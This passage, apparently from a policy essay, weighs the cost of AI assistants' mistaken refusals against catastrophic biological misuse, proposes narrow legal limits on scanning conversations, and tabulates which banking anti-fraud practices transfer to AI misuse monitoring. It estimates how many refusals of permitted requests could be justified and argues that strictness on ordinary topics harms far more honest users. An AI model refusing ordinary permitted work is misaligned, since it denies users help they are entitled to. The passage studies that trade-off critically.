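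Suppose instead that a biological attack would kill 100,000 people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the total loss would be $1 trillion. Most people who tried would fail whatever the assistant did, so refusing to help an attacker might lower the chance of success by only one in 100,000. That refusal would still prevent a loss of $10 million on average, enough to justify 500,000 mistaken refusals that cost $20 each.

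That figure depends on a guess that nobody can check. If a refusal lowered the attacker's chance by one in ten million, the acceptable number would fall to 5,000. A company can justify almost any level of caution by choosing a high enough estimate.

The same allowance makes no sense for ordinary topics. A company that accepted 500,000 mistaken refusals for every phisher it refused would cost honest users $10 million to prevent a loss of $20,000. Strictness on ordinary topics would also affect far more people. If one harmless conversation in 10,000 concerns the most dangerous parts of biology, refusing half of those means 50 mistaken refusals per million harmless conversations. If 5% touch on computer security, drugs, weapons or violence, refusing half of those means 25,000.

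Ordinary misuse may still do more damage in a typical year. FinCEN's analysis of overseas investment scams alone covered about $12.7 billion. This is a reason to monitor for fraud, but to respond more mildly and require stronger evidence before a ban.

De Mello Barreto suggests writing the distinction into law. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure. Companies could not pass on unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use what they received for any other purpose, even if it revealed a different crime.

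The structuring seizures, which fell mainly on businesses with lawful earnings, show why such a limit might be needed. But a scan confined to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure would not cover a user who describes shooting people at a school. Any company that looked for such users would do so by choice, under its own rules.

### Which banking practices transfer

The table assumes a general-purpose AI assistant with a very large number of users. Some answers would differ for a service open only to organisations that have proved who they are.

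| Banking practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging small pieces together | Yes | A split task, like a split deposit, is easier to recognise from several steps than from one |
| Checking a sample just below the alert threshold | Yes | It finds missed cases without a list of known offenders |
| Adding new information at each level of review | Yes | Reviewers who see only the same text tend to repeat the same mistakes |
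| Linking accounts | With changes | Shared cards and connections are useful clues, but no record follows an answer that a user copies elsewhere |
| Customer profiles | With changes | They suit programmes for vetted users, but most people never prove who they are, and asking them to would cost privacy |
| Typologies and red flags | With changes | Each sign needs a measured rate among honest users, who talk about almost everything |
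| Sharing information between institutions | With changes | Technical signs reveal little about a person, while a conversation can reveal a great deal |
| Reporting weak suspicions to the authorities | No | There may be no crime to trace, and US law may forbid the disclosure |
| A legal duty to monitor every customer | No | US courts might treat it as a government search, and EU law restricts general monitoring duties |
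| A fixed reporting threshold | No | Requests have no common unit to add up |
| Reviewing most activity afterwards | No | An assistant can ask, limit its answer or refuse before the harm happens |
| One standard of suspicion for every crime | No | A possible catastrophe justifies far more false alarms than a possible fraud |
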